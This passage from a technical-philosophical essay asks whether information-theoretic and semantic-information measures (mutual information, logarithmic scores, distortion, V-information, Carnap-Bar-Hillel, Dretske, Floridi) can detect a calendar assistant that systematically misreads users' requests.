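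There is a limit to this. If another intent beat the true one, the true one had at most half the probability, so each misreading loses at least one bit. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) proves a general bound, which for an AI that acts on its most probable reading gives:

average score ≤ H(M) − (1 − accuracy)

With two equally likely days, an assistant that misreads every request cannot score above zero, and one that scores 0.85 must be right at least 85% of the time. A high value of I(M;M̂) does not guarantee any level of accuracy. The score's bound on accuracy is weaker with four days, because an assistant that is always wrong can score up to 1 bit out of a possible 2.

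A tester can compare two assistants on the same requests without knowing p(M). Both scores subtract the same log₂ p(m), so that term cancels and the comparison depends only on the probabilities each assistant gave to the true intents. If the assistants see context C as well as the words U, the identity still holds with U and C in place of U. An assistant then scores lower if it fails to use an informative calendar.

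### Deciding how bad each mistake is

The logarithmic score treats all wrong days alike, but users don't. Shannon had already provided for this in the last part of his 1948 paper, on sources such as speech and music, whose signals vary continuously. No real channel can reproduce such a signal exactly, so the engineer has to decide how much inaccuracy is acceptable. Shannon introduced a function of the message sent and the message recovered that measures "how undesirable" the mismatch is. Engineers now call this a distortion measure. Applied to intents and readings, its average is:

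E[d(M,M̂)] = Σ p(m,m̂) d(m,m̂)

If distortion is 1 for every mistake and 0 for every correct reading, the average distortion is the error rate. The reversed assistant's average is 1, the worst possible result.

One misreading can be worse than another. Suppose the meeting has to approve a document due on Thursday. Booking Friday for a user who wanted Monday misses the deadline, so it has a distortion of 10. Booking Monday for a user who wanted Friday only leaves less time to prepare, so it has a distortion of 1. One assistant misreads a fifth of the Friday requests and no Monday requests, while another misreads a fifth of the Monday requests and no Friday requests. Both are 90% accurate, and both have 0.61 bits of mutual information, since swapping the names of the days turns one assistant into the other. The average distortion is 0.1 for the first assistant and 1 for the second.

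The less probable reading can also be the better one to act on when one mistake is worse than the other. Abbaschian models a listener as choosing the reading with the lowest expected loss. If an assistant thinks Friday is 80% likely and Monday 20%, its expected loss is 2 for booking Friday (a 20% chance of losing 10) and 0.8 for booking Monday (an 80% chance of losing 1). It should book Monday or, better still, ask.

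Rate-distortion theory connects these costs to information. Shannon considered all the communication systems that would meet a given standard of fidelity and took the one that transmits the least information. For intents and readings, this minimum is:

R(D) = min I(M;M̂), subject to E[d(M,M̂)] ≤ D

The minimum is taken over every possible way of assigning readings to intents. If two days are equally likely and each mistake counts as 1, R(D) is 1 − H₂(D) for error rates D up to one half, where H₂(D) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities D and 1 − D. An error rate of zero requires 1 bit, and an error rate of 10% requires 0.53 bits.

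The data-processing inequality implies that an AI that sees only the words can achieve average distortion D only if I(M;U) is at least R(D). Mutual information is therefore useful for setting a minimum that the users' words have to meet. If their words carry 0.53 bits about the day, no assistant can bring the error rate below 10% from the words alone.

Having the minimum mutual information needed for accurate interpretation doesn't guarantee accurate interpretation. The reversed assistant has the full bit it needs to make no errors, yet it misreads every request. Shannon proved that a system with enough capacity can achieve the required fidelity, but his proof relies on encoding long sequences of messages together and designing the receiver to match the code. Nobody designed a user's phrasing to match an assistant's interpretation of it.

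Distortion can also distinguish between assistants whose readings contain no information about users' intents. Suppose the request is completely ambiguous and the document is still due on Thursday. An assistant that always books Monday has an average distortion of 0.5, and one that always books Friday has 5, though both have zero mutual information with the users' intents.

The theory does not explain what determines how serious each error is. Shannon thought that for speech the structure of the ear and brain implicitly determines this, and that experiments could in principle reveal it. One of his examples, an "intelligibility" criterion, is the proportion of words that the listener misinterprets. For a calendar request, how serious an error is depends on a deadline that appears in neither the words nor their probabilities.

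### Deriving the penalty from how people use words

Chenguang Lu regards this dependence on outside judgement as a weakness. In *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025), he objects that people define distortion subjectively. He proposes deriving it from what words mean to the person or system receiving them.

Lu represents the meaning of an expression u by a truth function T(u|m), a number between 0 and 1 for how true the expression is of each possible case m. "Adult" has a sharp truth function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the age of 18, and "elderly" has one that rises gradually. Averaging over all cases gives the expression's logical probability, T(u) = Σ p(m) T(u|m), which is how true it tends to be in general. The semantic information that u conveys about a particular case is:

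log₂ [T(u|m) / T(u)]

An expression that is true of everything conveys no information, because T(u|m) and T(u) are both 1. A specific expression conveys a lot if it fits the case and a negative amount if it does not. The logarithm is the sum of log₂ [1/T(u)], which grows as the expression becomes more specific, and log₂ T(u|m), whose negative Lu treats as the distortion.

Suppose the reversed assistant treats "forward" as fully true of Friday and true of Monday to degree 1/9. With the two days equally likely, the logical probability of "forward" is 5/9. When a user writes "forward" and means Monday, the semantic information is log₂((1/9) ÷ (5/9)) = −2.32 bits.

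This matches the logarithmic score exactly, because Lu turns truth functions into probabilities with a version of Bayes' rule, q(m|u) = p(m) T(u|m) / T(u). Substituting this into the logarithmic score gives Lu's formula. Lu therefore obtains the same identity, in which average semantic information equals Shannon's mutual information minus the average divergence. Average semantic information is highest when the receiver's truth function for each word is proportional to how often senders use that word for each meaning. If people who mean Friday write "forward" 60% of the time, and people who mean Monday write it 30% of the time, the best truth function for "forward" is 1 for Friday and 0.5 for Monday.

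Lu also separates what a word means to the receiver from what the receiver expects in advance. In his example, a train passenger's phone shows them slightly off the railway line. The truth function of the map pointer is highest at the point shown and falls off with distance. Someone who also knows that the passenger is on a train will choose the nearest plausible point on the line. Similarly, an assistant can understand "forward" correctly and still choose the wrong day because it misjudges which days users tend to want. A tester would fix that fault differently from a misunderstanding of the word.

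Lu also plots the least Shannon information needed for each amount of semantic information. The curve is bowl-shaped, so one amount of Shannon information can correspond to two amounts of semantic information. He associates the lower amount with a sender who lies on purpose. A consistent liar transmits as much Shannon information as an honest speaker, and so does a speaker whose conventions are the opposite of the listener's.

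Truth functions can supply some of the asymmetry that users care about. In Lu's example, replacing "car" with "motor vehicle" loses detail but is never false, while replacing "motor vehicle" with "car" may be false, because the vehicle could be a truck. But this only partly meets his objection to subjective distortion measures, because someone still has to state the consequences of a misreading when they matter. Usage can show which days people call "forward", but not that missing Thursday's deadline is ten times worse than having less time to prepare.

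### The best possible reader and the reader at hand

All the measures based on Shannon's I(M;U) count any information that an ideal reader could extract from the words. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, argue that this is unrealistic. An intercepted message in a breakable code may have high mutual information with an enemy's plans but be useless to anyone without the computing power to break the code.

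Their alternative, predictive V-information, specifies which readers are available. V is a class of predictors, such as all the neural networks of a certain design. Each predictor f takes some words u and produces probabilities f[u] for the possible intents, and it can also predict without seeing any words, written f[∅]. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty that any member of the class can achieve:

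H_V(M|U) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[U](M)]

(Strictly, this is an infimum, meaning that the class may approach the value without reaching it.) V-information is the improvement that comes from seeing the words:

I_V(U→M) = H_V(M|∅) − H_V(M|U)

If the class of predictors V includes every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller classes, computation can increase V-information. For example, the request "move it to the day 1,000 days after Wednesday" determines the day of the week, but a reader that can't do the arithmetic learns nothing about the day from it. Rewriting the request as "Tuesday" adds no Shannon information, but it adds information that this reader can use. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for V-information, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage.

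V-information helps in judging whether a request suits a certain kind of AI, but not whether one particular AI understood it, because the formula always uses the best reader in the class V. Suppose V contains two completely confident assistants, one with the users' convention and one with the opposite convention. The V-information is 1 bit because the first assistant reads every request correctly, even if the users are talking to the second, which misreads every request.

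Shrinking the class to the assistant at hand only partly solves this, because Xu and colleagues require every class to include the option of ignoring the words, so that V-information is never negative. If the assistant gives the true day a probability of 0.1, ignoring the words and giving each day ½ scores better, so the V-information is zero. The measure then can't distinguish an assistant that systematically misreads its users from one that ignores what they say. Without the option to ignore the words, the calculation becomes the logarithmic score, which is −2.32.

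Pointwise V-information, the version for individual cases, can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative value as a case where the model would have done better without the input. But the measure still evaluates the best reader. Suppose Monday and Friday are equally common overall, but nine in ten users who write "forward" mean Monday and the tenth means Friday. The best reader gives Monday a probability of 0.9. For the tenth user, the value is log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −2.32 bits. It is negative because few users mean Friday by "forward", not because the reader is faulty.

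The same problem can arise when a tester trains a new model to work out users' intents from an assistant's readings. Given enough examples, the new model will learn that "Friday" from this assistant means Monday, and it will recover every intent. Its success shows that the readings contain the information about users' intents, but the assistant will still book the wrong day.

### What the repairs require

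The logarithmic score and the distortion measure both detect the reversed assistant, but a tester must know the true intent in each exchange to use them. Calculating mutual information requires slightly less knowledge, because the tester needs to know only which requests had the same intent, not what that intent was.

The logarithmic score also needs the AI's probabilities for the possible intents. An assistant that simply books a day doesn't reveal them, and treating its choice as 100% certain would give a score of minus infinity after a single mistake. Average distortion is easier to calculate here because it needs only the reading the AI settled on, but someone has to decide how serious each possible misreading is.

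Neither measure can correct for a tester's mistake about what users meant. Suppose the tester has a second AI label the requests instead of asking users what they meant. If the second AI also takes "forward" to mean Friday, its labels will agree with the assistant's readings every time. The average distortion will be zero and the logarithmic score will be high, even though every user gets the wrong day. The labels have to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed convention, such as a user's reply that they wanted Monday.

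## Does measuring content by logical probability help?

Almost every measure so far has depended on how often users mean or write particular things. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) proposed one that needs no such statistics because it depends only on what a sentence says. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought people were drawing conclusions about meaning that Shannon's theory didn't support, and wanted a theory that dealt with meaning explicitly. They also published a short journal article, *Semantic Information* (Bar-Hillel and Carnap, 1953).

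If measuring content by logical probability worked as a test of understanding, a tester could calculate how much information a request contains and how much the AI's interpretation of it contains, then compare the two.

### From possible states to amounts of information

The theory starts from the idea that a sentence has more content if it rules out more possibilities. The analyst chooses a simple language, which names a few individuals and a few properties that each individual either has or lacks. A state description states which of these properties each individual has, so it describes one complete possibility. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. That makes six yes-or-no facts and 2⁶ = 64 state descriptions.

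For the calendar assistant, suppose there is one meeting, which is earlier or later than planned, by video or in person, and 30 or 60 minutes long. These three features give 2³ = 8 state descriptions, such as "earlier, by video, 30 minutes".

The theory covers only statements, which are true or false, so it doesn't cover a request like "make the meeting earlier". The simplest fix is to replace a request with the statement that would be true if someone carried it out, which here is "the meeting is earlier". This statement rules out the four states in which the meeting is later.

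The content of a sentence s, written Cont(s), is the set of states it rules out. (Strictly, the authors use the negations of those state descriptions, but the count is the same.) To turn content into a number, the analyst gives each state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The logical probability m(s) is the total weight of the states in which s is true. The letter m stands for this measure from here on, and no longer for a particular intent. There are two measures of the amount of content:

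cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ m(s)

With all eight states weighted equally, the values are:

| Sentence | States ruled out | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Later | 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Earlier and by video | 6 | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| Earlier, by video and 30 minutes | 7 | 0.875 | 3 bits |
| Earlier or by video | 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 bits |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because they found that people's intuitions about amounts of information conflict. One intuition, which cont fits, is that the amounts in two sentences should add up when the sentences have no content in common. "Earlier" and "by video" do overlap. "Earlier" has already ruled out two of the four in-person states, so "by video" adds only 0.25. The other intuition is that each new, unrelated fact should count in full, however many came before it. Inf fits this one, since each feature of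 the meeting adds one bit.

A drawback of inf is that two sentences can carry more information together than the sum of what they carry separately. "The meeting is earlier if, and only if, it is a 30-minute video call" is true in four of the eight states, so it carries 1 bit. "Earlier" also carries 1 bit. Together they rule out all but one state, so they carry 3 bits. The authors give a similar example with 64 possibilities and argue that the result is reasonable because the second sentence makes a vague description completely specific.

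### How logical probability differs from Shannon's

The formula for inf looks like Shannon's, but where Shannon used how often a source sends each message, inf uses logical probability, which is how much of the space of possibilities a sentence leaves open, whether or not anyone ever sends it.

Suppose one user in ten writes "make the meeting earlier" and one in a thousand writes "bring the meeting forward in the week". In Shannon's terms, the common wording has a surprise value of 3.3 bits and the rare one 10 bits. If both mean that the meeting is earlier, they rule out the same four states, so each has an inf of 1 bit. Logical probability separates a request's content from how unusual its wording is, which Shannon's quantities don't do when applied to text.

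Carnap and Bar-Hillel also built averages that match Shannon's. In their example, Jones has a ¼ chance of being bright, ½ of being average and ¼ of being dull. Learning directly which he is would supply 1.5 bits on average. An intelligence test with three possible results supplies only 0.25 bits on average, and they identify the remaining 1.25 bits with Shannon's equivocation. A middling result supplies no information, because it leaves all three probabilities unchanged.

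If we replace Jones's intelligence with a user's intent and the test result with the AI's reading, the 0.25 bits becomes the mutual information between intent and reading. Like any mutual information, it would stay the same if someone swapped the names of the readings.

### Why "earlier" and "later" get the same numbers

The amounts for single sentences have a similar weakness. If a user asks for an earlier meeting and the assistant takes the request to mean a later one, the intent and the reading both have a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit, even though they are opposites.

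This follows from rules that Carnap and Bar-Hillel impose on m. One rule requires the weights to stay the same when a property is swapped with its negation, such as "earlier" with "later". Another requires the same when two properties are swapped, so an assistant that hears "by video" when the user said "earlier" still gets the right amount of content. A third treats all individuals alike, so moving the hiring meeting instead of the budget meeting makes no difference. The rules are sensible for a theory that has no reason to favour any property or individual in advance, but they guarantee that the amount of content can't reveal some of the most ordinary misreadings.

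A difference in amounts proves that something went wrong, since an intent with 2 bits and a reading with 1 cannot be the same. But equal amounts prove very little, because there are 28 ways to leave exactly two of the eight states open. A reading with the same 2 bits as "earlier and by video" could therefore have any of 27 wrong contents.

### What comparing the contents adds

The theory defines content as a set of ruled-out states before it assigns a number, and here the sets are more useful than the numbers. "Earlier" rules out the four later states and "later" rules out the four earlier ones. The two sets share no states, so comparing them reveals the reversal.

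Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the relative content of one sentence with respect to another as the states that the first rules out and the second does not. They use this to describe what a new sentence adds to existing knowledge, but a tester could apply it to an intent and a reading in both directions. States that the intent rules out and the reading doesn't are ones the AI wrongly left open. States that the reading rules out and the intent doesn't are ones the AI wrongly excluded. For a user who wants the meeting earlier and by video, and doesn't mind how long it is, the comparison gives:

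| AI's reading | inf | Wrongly left open | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and by video | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier, by video and 30 minutes | 3 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Later and by video | 2 bits | 2 | 2 |
| Later and in person | 2 bits | 2 | 2 |

The two columns on the right distinguish missing a condition from inventing one, which is useful to anyone trying to fix the assistant. Both are zero only when the assistant's reading is exactly right.

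The relative version of inf gives a more dramatic result for contradictory readings. It is the number of bits the intent would add for someone who already accepted the reading:

inf(M/M̂) = −log₂ [m(M and M̂) / m(M̂)]

If the reading is "earlier", the intent adds 1 bit, that the meeting is by video. If the reading is "later and by video", no state satisfies both the reading and the intent, so the figure is infinite, much like the logarithmic score of an assistant that was certain of the wrong day. The formula has to be applied in both directions, because the reading with the invented 30 minutes already implies everything in the intent and so gets zero, the best possible score.

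Counting states has a limitation too. The last two rows of the table have the same counts, although "later and by video" gets the video call right and "later and in person" gets nothing right. To tell them apart, the tester has to look at which states each reading rules out. The intent and "later and by video" both rule out all four in-person states, which are exactly the content of "by video". The intent and "later and in person" also rule out four states in common, but these are a mixture of earlier in-person meetings and later video calls, and don't correspond to any feature the user asked for.

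The comparison works, but logical probability adds little to it. A tester needs the user's true intent, written as a sentence in the same language as the reading, and with that could compare the two without weighting any states. The comparison also treats every state as equally important, so the tester still needs a distortion measure if a wrong day matters more than a wrong length.

### Requests that contradict themselves

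Suppose a user writes, "Move Wednesday's meeting earlier in the week, to Friday." No state fits this request, so its logical probability m is 0, cont is at its maximum of 1 and inf is infinite. By these measures the request is as informative as possible, but an assistant can't act on it without working out which part is wrong. Philosophers call this result the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel anticipated that their measure would rate a contradiction as maximally informative, and they defended this result. They did not intend semantic information to imply truth, so a false sentence that says a great deal is highly informative in their sense. They write that a contradiction "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true", and add that no ideal receiver would accept one.

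The defence is consistent, and separating content from truth suits the present purpose because a wrong reading also has content, which the tester wants to know. The defence is less convincing as an account of what makes a message useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) identifies two sources of unease among philosophers: that information need not be true, and that a measure of this kind is supposed to explain informativeness.

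The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids the paradox by counting only true content as information, but this creates other problems. In *Two paradoxes of semantic information*, Ferguson (2015) constructs statements that theories of this type, which require information to be true, must treat as both conveying and not conveying information. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's theory handles the same statements without inconsistency.

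The Informational Turn's *Paraconsistent Semantic Information* considers another option, replacing classical logic with the Logic of Paradox, in which a sentence can be both true and false. The meeting could then be both earlier and not earlier in some states, so the contradictory request would no longer rule out every state. But a calendar can't record such a state, and the assistant would still have to ask the user what they meant.

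The paradox is harmless for the state-by-state comparison because a reading that rules out every state also rules out the ones the user wanted, and the tester counts those exclusions as errors.

### What reasoning adds

At the other extreme, "the meeting is earlier or later" is true in every state, so its cont and inf are both zero. The same holds for any mathematical truth, including Carnap and Bar-Hillel's example, "17 × 19 = 323", which many people would have to work out.

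The same applies to the conclusions of valid arguments. Suppose a user writes that the meeting should be by video if it moves earlier, and also if it moves later. It follows that the meeting should be by video. The first condition rules out the two earlier in-person states, and the second rules out the two later ones. Those four states are the whole content of "by video", so the conclusion adds nothing to what the user wrote, but an assistant that fails to draw it may book a room.

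The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction". *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes him asking, "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" Carnap and Bar-Hillel held that such truths may carry plenty of information in a psychological sense, which varies from person to person, but that their theory concerns a different sense. This defends the theory but leaves psychological information unmeasured.

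In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka observes that a sentence does not always reveal directly which alternatives it excludes, and some look possible until someone rules them out by reasoning. Surface information counts these as open, while depth information excludes them from the start. Depth information is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's semantic information, and deduction never increases it. Deduction can increase surface information, and Hintikka took that increase as a measure of what we learn from reasoning.

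This doesn't help with the meeting. D'Agostino and Floridi explain that surface information grows only when a reasoning step introduces new individuals, which happens in some arguments about relations between things. For combinations of yes-or-no features, surface and depth information coincide, so the conclusion about the video call still adds no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hintikka's attempt as "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful".

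D'Agostino and Floridi argue that even yes-or-no reasoning can be informative because it can be hard. Checking every state is easy with three features, but 30 features give more than a billion states, and most computer scientists believe no method is fast in every case. It seems strange to say that someone already has information they could not extract in any practical amount of time.

Their alternative depends on how a person reaches a conclusion. To get from the user's two conditions to "by video", an assistant has to suppose that the meeting is earlier, see what follows, and then do the same supposing that it is later, though the user asserted neither. D'Agostino and Floridi call these temporary suppositions virtual information, and they grade reasoning by how deeply it nests them. They count reasoning as uninformative only if it needs none. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization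 of Logic* (2013) develops this idea into a reply that takes account of real reasoners, who can get closer and closer to the ideal as their computing resources grow.

A graded theory helps diagnose errors. If an assistant gets a room booking wrong, it may have lacked the information it needed, or had it and failed to reason far enough. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures can't distinguish these cases, but a graded theory at least indicates how much reasoning the request demanded.

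### The choice of language and weights

All the figures for the meeting depend on a language with three features. Ordinary English allows infinitely many possible states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Carnap and Bar-Hillel avoided this problem by using very simple languages, which they admitted were too simple for science.

Every measure that satisfies Carnap and Bar-Hillel's rules gives the eight states of a single meeting equal weight, so the choice of measure matters only when there are several meetings. If every combined state has the same weight, past meetings have no bearing on new ones. After two video meetings, the statement that a third is also by video still carries 1 bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel call this method simple but ultimately unacceptable, because nobody who used it could learn from experience.

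Their preferred alternative, m*, gives equal weight to each pattern, meaning how many individuals have each combination of properties. It then divides that weight evenly among the states that fit the pattern. Few states fit a uniform pattern, so each of them gets more weight, and repeated observations of one kind make another of that kind more probable. In a language whose only property is "by video", after two video meetings the probability that the third is also by video is now ¾, and a report that it is carries 0.42 bits. If the language also records whether each meeting is long or short, the probability falls to ⅔ and the content of the report rises to 0.58 bits, even though nobody has mentioned length.

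The authors accept that amounts of information are relative to a language and offer a way to compare languages. An efficient language divides the possibilities so that its categories are about equally likely. They imagine a New Yorker who calls temperatures above 75°F warm, below 40°F cold and the rest temperate. In San Francisco, that person would call almost every day temperate, and would do better to move the boundaries to 50°F and 60°F.

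Efficiency is a reasonable standard for weather reports, but an efficient language can still lack distinctions a user cares about. If the language has no property for whether the client is invited, the theory will treat a reading that leaves the client out as identical to the user's intent. The theory can therefore represent this misunderstanding only if the analyst anticipates it.

### Real senders, real receivers and real requests

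Carnap and Bar-Hillel never claimed to solve this problem. They assign questions at Weaver's semantic level to pragmatics, the study of language in use. Their theory describes what a sentence would convey to an ideal receiver who has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and draws every consequence at once. They compare the theory to the physics of ideal gases, which is valuable even though no real gas is ideal.

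The comparison with an ideal gas is only partly fair, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel gave no corresponding measure for a real listener. They did describe two ways in which the same sentence can convey different information to sender and receiver.

Two people can get different information from the same sentence because they interpret it as belonging to different languages, as when a user and an assistant follow opposite conventions for "forward". They can also evaluate the sentence against different evidence, which the authors thought was more common. Suppose a user writes that the meeting should be earlier or by video. An assistant that knows nothing else gets 0.42 bits. An assistant that can see there are no earlier slots learns that the meeting has to be by video, and gets 1 bit. The theory can represent both kinds of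 mismatch, but only if the analyst already knows which language and which evidence each side is using.

Requests raise the same difficulty. For letters or sound waves, which aren't statements either, the paper suggests using the statement that someone has transmitted them. For a request, that statement would be "the user sent the words 'make the meeting earlier'", which describes the text, not what the user wants.

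Replacing a request with the statement that it has been fulfilled is better, but it doesn't distinguish what the user wants from what happens. A meeting must be either 30 or 60 minutes long, while a user may want one, want the other or not care. The analyst could describe intents properly with statements such as "the user wants the meeting earlier". Each of the three features then has three possibilities, which makes 27 states instead of eight. With equal weights, "the user wants it earlier" has a logical probability of ⅓ and an inf of 1.58 bits. The same request had an inf of 1 bit before, and the only change is how the analyst translated it.

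Any such translation also requires the analyst to know what the words mean. "Make it earlier" is clear, but "move Wednesday's meeting forward two days" could mean earlier or later. The analyst has to translate it before the theory can assign it any content, and the assistant might get the choice between those two meanings wrong. The cautious option is to translate it as "two days earlier or two days later", but if we already know that the meeting is moving two days, this rules out nothing and its information content is zero.

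## Does it help to require that information be true?

An assistant's statement about a request can be true or false, even though the request itself cannot. If the assistant reports that "the user wants the meeting earlier" and the user wants it later, the report is false. Carnap and Bar-Hillel deliberately left truth out of their theory, so the amount of content it assigns to a statement doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. Other philosophers defend the veridicality thesis, the claim that only true content counts as information. If they are right, an AI that misreads a request has lost information by definition, and a measure consistent with the thesis should be lower when that happens.

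### Dretske's requirement of certainty

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued for a truth requirement in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which he summarised in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). He thought Shannon's averages left out what people ordinarily mean by information, which belongs to a particular signal. One can average how much information two messages carry, but there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. By his definition, a signal r carries the information that F is so if, and only if:

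P(F | r, k) = 1, while P(F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows. F must be certain given k and the signal, but not given k alone. A signal therefore cannot carry false information. Dretske holds that false information is no more a kind of information than "a decoy duck is a kind of duck".

Suppose a user asks to move a Wednesday meeting "forward two days", and half the people who write this mean Friday while the other half mean Monday. The probability that this user wants Friday is ½, so the words don't carry the information that the user wants Friday, even if that is what the user wants. They carry only the information that the user wants Monday or Friday. Someone with background knowledge can learn more from the same words. Dretske gives the example of a chess player who knows that other pieces occupy all but two of the squares a knight could have reached. When the player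 learns that the knight is not on one of those two squares, they also learn that it is on the other. An assistant that knows this user never wants meetings on Mondays can similarly learn from "forward two days" that the user wants Friday.

A habit of using "forward" to mean Friday that holds nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits by Shannon's measure, but on Dretske's account the assistant still lacks the information that the user wants Friday. He compares such cases to seeing Jimmy come through the door when it might be his twin brother Johnny. Even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour, an observer can't see that it is Jimmy. The regularity must also be more than a coincidence. If six users in a log wrote "forward" and all happened to want Friday, that would not make Friday certain for the seventh.

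Dretske gave three reasons for requiring certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a request could carry the information that the user wants the meeting earlier (0.91) and the information that they want it by video (0.91), but not that they want both, which might have a probability of only 0.83. Second, information could disappear as people passed it on, because each step in a chain of messages could meet the threshold while the whole chain did not. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody knows that a ball drawn at random is red until they look.

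Hardly any signal meets this standard if every possibility counts. A user who writes "move it to Friday" may have mistyped, or a colleague may be at the keyboard. Dretske replied that communication always depends on conditions people treat as fixed, such as the spring in a meter, and that the chance that these conditions fail counts as zero. He admitted that deciding what to treat as fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. A tester would likewise have to decide whether to treat the chance of a typing error as zero.

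Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, called the requirement of certainty a mistake, though not one that was fatal to Dretske's general plan. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, ask only that the signal make F more likely:

P(F | r) > P(F | not r)

A ringing doorbell carries information about a visitor because visitors are more likely when it rings, even if this time a child rang it and ran away. By this account, "forward" from someone who usually means Friday carries information about wanting Friday, even on the rare occasion when they want Monday. An assistant that then books Friday has misread the user but made sensible use of the information it had. As Scarantino and Piccinini point out, Dretske accepted that information *about* something comes in degrees. He denied this only of information *that* something is so.

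### How a reading can be false

To say that an AI misread a request, we need to be able to say what its reading was, even when that reading is wrong. This is difficult for Dretske because information in his sense is never wrong. The reversed assistant and its users each follow a completely regular convention, so when the assistant's reading is "Friday", it is certain that the user wants Monday. By Dretske's definition, the reading therefore carries the information that the user wants Monday, which is true. The definition fails to detect the reversal for the same reason that mutual information does.

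Dretske recognised that beliefs, unlike information, can be false. He proposed that the content of an internal state is the kind of information it developed to carry during learning. If the state later occurs without carrying that information, the result is a false belief. Suppose an assistant learned from people who wrote "forward" only when they meant Friday. The state that "forward" produces in it then has the content "the user wants Friday", which is false when a user has the opposite convention.

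The proposal faces what philosophers call the disjunction problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, cats are not the only cause of thoughts about cats, because people sometimes mistake a small dog for one. If a thought's content depends on what causes it, it is unclear why the thought means "cat" and not "cat or small dog". If it meant "cat or small dog", having it in response to a small dog would not be a mistake. A language model has almost certainly learned from people who use "forward" in both ways. The state that the word produces in the model might then mean "Monday or Friday", which would be correct whichever day the user meant.

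The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that the mistaken cases depend on the correct ones. People would not have "cat" thoughts about dogs if they never had them about cats. This is plausible for cats, but it doesn't help with "forward", because neither group of speakers is making a mistake that depends on the other group's usage.

An assistant can avoid some of this difficulty by stating its interpretation in words. "The user wants the meeting on Friday" has a shared meaning that doesn't depend on what caused the assistant to produce it, and anyone who knows what the user wants can tell whether the sentence is true.

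### Floridi's distance from the truth

Luciano Floridi's theory of semantic information applies to the assistant's statement "the user wants X", but not to the user's request itself. He defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful. ("Truthful" allows him to include maps, which are accurate or inaccurate but not exactly true or false.) *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information* (Floridi, 2007) sets aside orders such as "close the window!", along with invitations and instructions.

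Floridi (2004), in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, measures how far a statement is from the actual situation by a number ϑ (the Greek letter theta) between −1 and 1. A statement that describes the situation exactly has a ϑ of 0. True statements get higher values as they become vaguer, up to 1 for a statement that is true in every possible situation. False statements get negative values, down to −1 for a contradiction. The degree of informativeness is:

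ι = 1 − ϑ²

Contradictions therefore score 0 instead of the maximum, which is how Floridi avoids the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox. He calculates ϑ differently for false and true statements:

Inaccuracy, for false statements: ϑ = −e/l

Vacuity, for true but incomplete statements: ϑ = n/N

Here l is the number of elementary claims in the statement and e is how many of them are wrong. N is the number of possible situations and n is how many of them fit the statement. Take the meeting with three two-way features, and a user who wants it earlier, by video and 30 minutes long. There are eight possible situations, and the results are:

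| AI's statement of what the user wants | True? | ϑ | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, by video, 30 minutes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Earlier and by video | Yes | 2/8 | 0.94 |
| Earlier | Yes | 4/8 | 0.75 |
| Earlier, by video, 60 minutes | No | −1/3 | 0.89 |
| Later, by video, 30 minutes | No | −1/3 | 0.89 |
| Later, in person, 30 minutes | No | −2/3 | 0.56 |
| Later, in person, 60 minutes | No | −1 | 0 |

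Floridi's formulas don't quite meet his own requirements. The exact description fits one situation in eight, so the vacuity formula would give it a ϑ of 1/8, and his separate rule that exact statements get zero has to override it. The reading that is wrong on every feature gets −1, the value he reserves for contradictions, even though it merely happens to be false. He also wanted the first errors to reduce informativeness more than later ones, but the formula does the opposite. The first wrong feature lowers it by 0.11, the second by 0.33 and the third by 0.56.

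### Is a near miss better than a vague truth?

A complete reading with one feature wrong scores 0.89, while the true but incomplete "earlier" scores 0.75. Floridi expected results like this, writing that a slightly inaccurate falsehood may be preferable in practice to a very vague truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a caterer for an event with 200 guests. The false statement that 201 people will come is more useful to the caterer than the true statement that between 100 and 200 will.

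The caterer's example works because being wrong by one guest hardly matters. Booking 60 minutes instead of 30 may be nearly as harmless, but moving the meeting later is harmful when its attendees have to approve a document due on Thursday, and both errors score 0.89. An assistant that has understood only "earlier" also has an obvious reason to ask about the rest, while one with a complete but wrong reading may go ahead without asking. The ranking is therefore acceptable only where a near miss does little harm, and identifying those cases requires a distortion measure.

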